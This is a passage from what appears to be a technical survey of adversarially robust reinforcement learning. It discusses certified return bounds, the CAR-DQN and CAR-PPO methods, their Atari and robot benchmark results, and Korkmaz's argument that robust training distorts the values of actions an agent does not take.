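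$$\min_{q:\; D_{\phi}(q \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon'} \; -\frac{1}{k} \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[e^{-kG}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of episodes without an attack, $q$ is any distribution within a divergence $\varepsilon'$ of $p$, and the adversary's budget determines $\varepsilon'$. For small $k$, the logarithmic expression is approximately the mean return minus $k/2$ times the variance of the return. The minimum is taken over infinitely many distributions, but an equivalent problem has only two unknowns, and the program can estimate its solution from ordinary episodes. A correction for sampling error makes the resulting bound hold with 99% confidence.

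They tested policies on Lunar Lander, cartpole and a problem about when to repair a machine. Moderate risk aversion in training usually raised the certified bound, especially for large budgets, but too much lowered it. On Lunar Lander, the bound on average return improved as the risk parameter went from 0.3 to 0.7 and dropped at 0.8. In the machine problem, a risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision, but a very risk-averse policy spends too much on repairs.

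Part of the improvement comes from how the certificate is calculated. Its lower bound is the minimum reached by moving probability from the best episodes to the worst, so a policy with fewer bad episodes gets a higher bound even if its reaction to false observations is unchanged. Li, Panda and Xiang call their work the first to improve such certificates rather than only calculate them, but *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) had already proposed training to maximise a certified radius.

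These certificates apply only to the policy with noise added, and they cover a weaker adversary than the robot tests use. Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the adversary alters only the first observation. Both their work and *CAMP in the Odyssey* set one budget for the entire episode, whereas the adversaries in the robot tests get a new budget at every step. An attacker who shifts all 11 components of Hopper's observation by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps makes a total change of about 7.9 in Euclidean distance, but the certificates for Lunar Lander cover only total changes of less than 1.

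## Whether robustness must cost return: CAR-DQN and the objection from action values

Weights and limits on the return gap presuppose that an agent must give up some ordinary return to become robust. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that most practical tasks require no such sacrifice, because the best policy without attacks is also the best policy under them. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that robust training does a different kind of harm by distorting an agent's estimates of what its actions are worth.

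### An adversary who cannot change the best action

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with no attacks. Li and colleagues assume that

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s},a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat{s} \in N(s).$$

In other words, the adversary can never make a state look like one that calls for a different action. This is plausible for faint noise on a video game's image, since the noise does not move objects such as the ball.

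Their main theorem follows almost immediately. The ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for the reported state, which by assumption is also the best action for the true state. It therefore earns the optimal return against every adversary, without needing memory.

To connect this result to training, Li and colleagues define a robust Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{car}} Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat{s} \in N(s')} Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat{s},a')\big)\Big].$$

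The agent picks the action that looks best at the false observation $\hat{s}$, but receives that action's value in the true state $s'$. The adversary chooses $\hat{s}$ to make this value as low as possible. WocaR's operator also takes this minimum, but for a fixed policy, whereas here the policy changes with $Q$. A tiny change in $Q$ can switch the preferred action and make the minimum jump, so applying the operator repeatedly is not guaranteed to converge. Under the assumption, however, applying the operator to $Q^*$ returns $Q^*$.

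The driver's problem violates the assumption because the best action is to drive fast when the road is clear and slow when a car is close, and the adversary can swap the two views. Better training cannot remove this trade-off, since only the ordinary policy has a nominal return of 8 and only always driving at medium speed guarantees 7 under attack. If the budget were too small to make a close car look far away, the assumption would hold and the ordinary policy would have no gap.

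The small grid of Zhang and colleagues, where an adversary led even an exactly optimal policy into traps, is a similar case.

### How rare the exceptions are

Li and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that it can fail only at states within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate the volume of these states at around $\varepsilon^d$ for observations with $d$ components, which is negligible when $d$ is large.

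They prove this estimate only for smooth values with a finite number of ties. Ties usually form a surface, the boundary between states where one action is best and states where another is. If a flat boundary parallel to one face cuts a unit cube in half, a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the cube lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, however many components the state has. With 11 components and $\varepsilon = 0.075$, that is 15% of the states, compared with less than a billionth around a single tied point. Volume also doesn't measure how often an agent visits a state. A cartpole agent spends much of its time near the boundary between pushing left and pushing right, because the pole is balanced there.

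A better defence relies on smoothness. Suppose each action's optimal value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. A false observation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true state can then lead the ordinary optimal policy to an action at most $2L\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, so the policy's return gap is at most $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gap is at most 2 when returns can reach 100, so the assumption may fail at many states and still do little harm. This bound doesn't help the driver, because the value of going fast drops from 10 to 0 between two states that the adversary can swap.

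In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the assumption with a restriction on the adversary, who may present only states with the same best action as the true state. The theorem then holds in every task, but it no longer covers an adversary who makes a close car look far away. The theory also requires a finite set of actions. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's torques, the best action usually changes slightly with every change of state, so an adversary under this restriction could do almost nothing.

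### Why ordinary training still produces fragile agents

If the optimal policy is robust, the failures of ordinary agents need another explanation. Li and colleagues attribute them to how training measures error. An agent learns only an approximation $Q$ of $Q^*$, and ordinary training keeps the average error small but can still leave large errors in a few places.

Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, one of two actions is always better by 1, and the adversary can shift an observation by up to 0.01. A network's values are perfect except in 100 intervals, each a millionth wide and spaced 0.01 apart, where it overrates the worse action by 2. Its average error for that action is 0.0002, and without an attack it chooses wrongly in only 0.01% of states. But the adversary can cause a mistake in any state, because one of these intervals is always within reach. Keeping the largest error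 below 0.5 would prevent this, since two errors of less than 0.5 cannot reverse a difference of 1.

The infinity norm, $\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty$, measures the largest error. Norms with finite $p$, $\|Q-Q^*\|_p$, average the errors after raising them to the power $p$. Li and colleagues prove that in some tasks, $Q$ can have an arbitrarily small error in any finite norm and still be vulnerable at almost every state. In the same tasks, if the largest error is $\delta$, the vulnerable states have a volume of at most about $2\varepsilon$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. The $2\varepsilon$ comes from a boundary where the best action changes, so the example that supports the infinity norm violates the consistency assumption.

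The theorem shows only that badly placed errors are possible. The evidence that training produces them is that attacks easily fool ordinary agents.

Since $Q^*$ is unknown, an agent reduces its Bellman error instead, the difference between $Q$ and $\mathcal{T}_B Q$, where

$$(\mathcal{T}_B Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

For the largest error, a standard argument gives

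$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\|\mathcal{T}_B Q - Q\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a Bellman error below 0.001 everywhere guarantees that every estimated value is within 0.1 of its true value. Li and colleagues prove that a small Bellman error in an $L^p$ norm with finite $p$ gives no such guarantee.

### CAR-DQN

CAR-DQN (Consistent Adversarial Robust Deep Q-Network) approximates the largest Bellman error in four steps:

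1. The program draws a batch of stored steps, each with a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, a reward $r_i$ and a next state $s'_i$.
2. It computes the usual DQN target, $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s'_i,a')$, where $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network.
3. For each step it finds or bounds the largest error in the neighbourhood, $e_i = \max_{\hat{s} \in N(s_i)} |y_i - Q(\hat{s},a_i)|$, using either PGD or interval bounds.
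4. It minimises $\sum_i \alpha_i e_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$ proportional to $e^{e_i/\tau}$. A small $\tau$ concentrates on the largest error in the batch, and an infinite $\tau$ weights all errors equally.

The target is computed for the true state, because the training data do not show what would have followed from $\hat{s}$. The network is therefore trained to assign every state in a neighbourhood the value of the state at its centre, which is impossible where confusable states have different values.

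With squared errors and equal weights, a simplified version of the loss is lowest when each speed gets its average value at both views. If both roads are equally common, these values are 5 for fast, 7 for medium, 6 for slow and 1 for stopping, so the driver always goes at medium speed, which is the best worst-case policy. If the road is clear 95% of the time, the values become 9.5, 8.8, 6 and 1, and the driver goes fast towards a visible car. Where the assumption fails, this loss leads to the same kind of compromise as earlier objectives that average over states.

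### What the Atari tests show

Li and colleagues started every robust agent from the same ordinary agent and trained each for another 4.5 million steps, raising the budget from 0 to 1/255. The table shows scores in RoadRunner with true observations and under PGD attacks of three sizes. CAR-DQN used interval bounds.

| Agent | True observations | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
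| SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

At the training budget of 1/255, CAR-DQN lost almost no return under attack and scored higher than the undefended agent except in Freeway. In BankHeist it scored 1,350 with true observations and 1,348 under attack. In Freeway it scored 33.2 in both cases, slightly below the undefended agent's 33.9. In Pong it kept its perfect score of 21 even at 5/255. These results support the claim that robustness to very faint noise need not reduce return. They do not extend to adversaries that plan ahead, because both attacks in the Atari tests, PGD and MinBest, are myopic.

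When Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN for larger budgets in RoadRunner, its score with true observations did fall, from 49,398 at a budget of 1/255 to 47,348 at 3/255 and 42,545 at 5/255, a total drop of 14%. RADIAL lost more, falling from 46,224 to 35,160. Either the larger budget creates a real conflict between states, or the stricter task is harder for the network to learn.

An ablation at 1/255 shows which part of the loss matters. Each cell lists the score with true observations, then the score under PGD.

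| Bellman error minimised | RoadRunner | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no search of the neighbourhood | 43,795 / 0 | 1,326 / 27 |
| Largest in each neighbourhood, equal weights | 40,890 / 36,760 | 1,326 / 1,316 |
| Largest in each neighbourhood, $\tau = 1$ | 49,500 / 48,230 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| Only the largest in the batch | 25,160 / 24,540 | 1,308 / 1,289 |

Most of the robustness comes from searching each neighbourhood, even when the program then averages over states. The average of the local maxima is also large for the tiny intervals, because every neighbourhood contains one. Extra weight on the worst cases helps in RoadRunner, but using only the worst case, which is the closest version to a true infinity norm, halves the score. The experiments therefore support using the largest error in each neighbourhood more strongly than using the largest error over all states.

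### Robots, and a cost that comes from the search

In 2025 Li and colleagues applied the same weighting to PPO. CAR-PPO looks for the false observation that most lowers PPO's clipped objective and adds the resulting loss to the ordinary one. In another paper, from December 2025, Li and colleagues tested plain worst-case training and a new method, BAR-PPO. The table gives the score with true observations, then the lowest score under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

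| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3,081 / 79 | 4,622 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| Worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |
| CAR-PPO | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

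CAR-PPO scored higher than plain PPO with true observations on three of the four robots, so robustness reduced its return little, if at all, on those three. It still lost 55% of its score under attack on Hopper and 38% on Ant. Its results also depend on $\tau$. On HalfCheetah, changing $\tau$ from 1,000 to 100 lowered its two scores to 3,291 and 2,991. The table shows the version that searches with PGD, at the settings Li and colleagues chose for their main comparison. Other settings raised the lowest score on two robots, to 1,990 on Hopper and 3,197 on Ant.

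Worst-case training alone lowered the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the search for a policy rather than to a conflict between robustness and return. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the objective for fragile policies, which leaves valleys between the robust ones. A gradient method can therefore stop at a robust policy with a poor return, as happened from about a third of the starting policies in a small example. BAR-PPO uses a milder adversary, which maximises the change in the action distribution, and mixes in ordinary PPO training. It recovered most or all of the lost return on every robot. The paper doesn't compare it with CAR-PPO, whose lowest scores were better on all four robots.

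These results show that part of the usual loss in return is avoidable, but they cannot show that all of it is, because nobody knows the best possible return under attack on these robots.

### Korkmaz's objection: the values of actions not taken

In Korkmaz's paper, "counterfactual" refers to actions the agent did not take. An agent has accurate counterfactual values if $Q(s,a)$ is right for these actions as well as for its preferred one. Counterfactual error compares the outcome when the agent receives a true observation with the outcome when it receives a false one. An agent can have a large error of one kind and none of the other.

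Korkmaz's target is invariance, the requirement that the highest-valued action be the same throughout each neighbourhood. The first theorem uses two states at distance 1 and a value function linear in the state. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the optimal values are as follows.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

A linear function that matches these four values gives each action a straight line between the states. The two lines cross at a distance of $\varepsilon/(2+\varepsilon) \approx 0.024$ from state 1, which is within the budget, so an adversary can switch the preferred action in state 1. Raising the values in state 1 to 0.8 and 0.7 moves the crossing to a distance of 1/3, which makes the function invariant at both states. It still picks the right actions, but it overestimates the best value in state 1 by a factor of 160.

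Here robustness conflicts with accurate values, not with return. Both functions rank the best action first in both states, so they lead to the same return without an attack. The accurate function also loses very little under attack, since each wrong action in state 1 reduces the return by only 0.005.

A second theorem concerns a version of the SA-DQN penalty that omits the margin at which the real penalty stops falling. It considers two states, and every action leads from one to the other. Action 1 is best in state 1 and worst in state 2, action 2 is the reverse, and action 3 is second in both. Suppose the optimal values in each state, from best to worst, are 1, 0.11 and 0.10. Raising the weights for actions 1 and 2 by 5% and lowering those for action 3 by 5% changes these values to 1.05, 0.1045 and 0.105. The best action's value is now too high, and the other two actions have swapped ranks.

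With a budget of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this change lowers the total penalty by about 0.096 and raises the average squared Bellman error by 0.0014. The distorted values therefore give a lower training loss, because the penalty falls as the best action's lead over the next-best action grows. SA-DQN's penalty stops falling once the lead reaches its margin of 1, but that would not prevent the distortion here, since the lead under attack is only about 0.8. RADIAL's loss cannot go below zero, and in this example it is already zero with accurate values, so distorting them would not lower it. CAR-DQN's loss does not reward a larger lead. The theorem therefore does not apply to robust training in general.

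Neither theorem shows what a deep network must do. Unlike a linear function, a deep network can stay flat around one state and change quickly further away. Experiments are needed to determine whether training distorts its values.

### Forcing an agent to take its second choice

Korkmaz compared ordinary and robust DQN agents in three Atari games. In a random fraction of states, the agent had to take its second-ranked action in one test and its lowest-ranked action in another. The performance drop was the score lost divided by the difference between the agent's normal score and the lowest possible score. The table gives the average drop over fractions from 0 to 1, which is the area under the curve of drop against fraction.

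| Game | Forced action | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Second-ranked | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| BankHeist | Lowest-ranked | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Second-ranked | 0.247 | 0.414 |
| RoadRunner | Lowest-ranked | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Second-ranked | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| Freeway | Lowest-ranked | 0.311 | 0.241 |

If an agent ranks its actions correctly, its second choice should do less harm than its last. The second choice did less harm for the ordinary agents, though only barely in Freeway, but it did more harm than the last choice for the robust agents in all three games. Korkmaz also found that robust agents estimated a higher value for the best action than ordinary agents that earned similar rewards.

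The robust method in the table is unnamed, but separate graphs show a similar contrast between CAR-DQN and ordinary agents. Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* adds results for RADIAL. The distortion therefore occurs beyond the cases the theorem covers, and the theorem does not explain why it occurs in CAR-DQN.

Korkmaz describes the values of unchosen actions after robust training as random. Random rankings would make the two drops about equal, but here their order reversed. In SA-DQN, this may happen because the penalty lowers the value of the highest-valued unchosen action, which is often a good alternative, until worse actions rank above it.

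### Whether the ranking matters

An agent that always takes its highest-valued action never uses the order of the others. Korkmaz observed that the agents earned similar rewards, which confirms that a distorted ranking need not reduce ordinary return. The distortion can still do harm when something else uses the values. CARRL, for example, compares each action's lowest value over the neighbourhood. A CARRL driver who sees "far" would choose going slow, whose lowest value is 6, over stopping, whose lowest value is 1. If training had swapped these two values, the ordinary driver would still go fast on a clear road, but the CARRL driver would stop. The same kind of error could affect WocaR's importance weight, which is the difference between the highest and lowest action values.

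RAD and ACoE do not require the same action at neighbouring observations, so Korkmaz's theorems do not apply to them. The DQN form of ACoE is also less likely to distort action values, because Belaire and colleagues keep the ordinary values in one network and the error in another. RAD-DRN separates value and regret in the same way. The PPO versions do not rank actions by value, although the code they share with WocaR may include a consistency penalty. Korkmaz tested none of these methods, but the forced-action test would be easy to run on the DQN versions.

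The argument that robustness need not reduce return is relevant to RAD and ACoE, because both subtract an error from the return even when no sacrifice is necessary. Suppose the driver can choose only between medium speed and stopping. Medium is best on both roads, so the consistency assumption holds and no attack can lower the return. When the view is "far", CCER still gives medium an error of 4, so medium scores $9 - 4\beta$ and stopping scores 1. The driver stops only if the weight $\beta$ exceeds 2.

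Under the consistency assumption, a weight of at most 1 does not change which action is best for a single decision. Both objectives then average the reward at the observed state with either the lowest reward in the neighbourhood or the expected reward under the belief, and an action that is best in every state also has the best average. This guarantee does not hold over several steps, because the errors compare immediate rewards while the assumption concerns long-run values.
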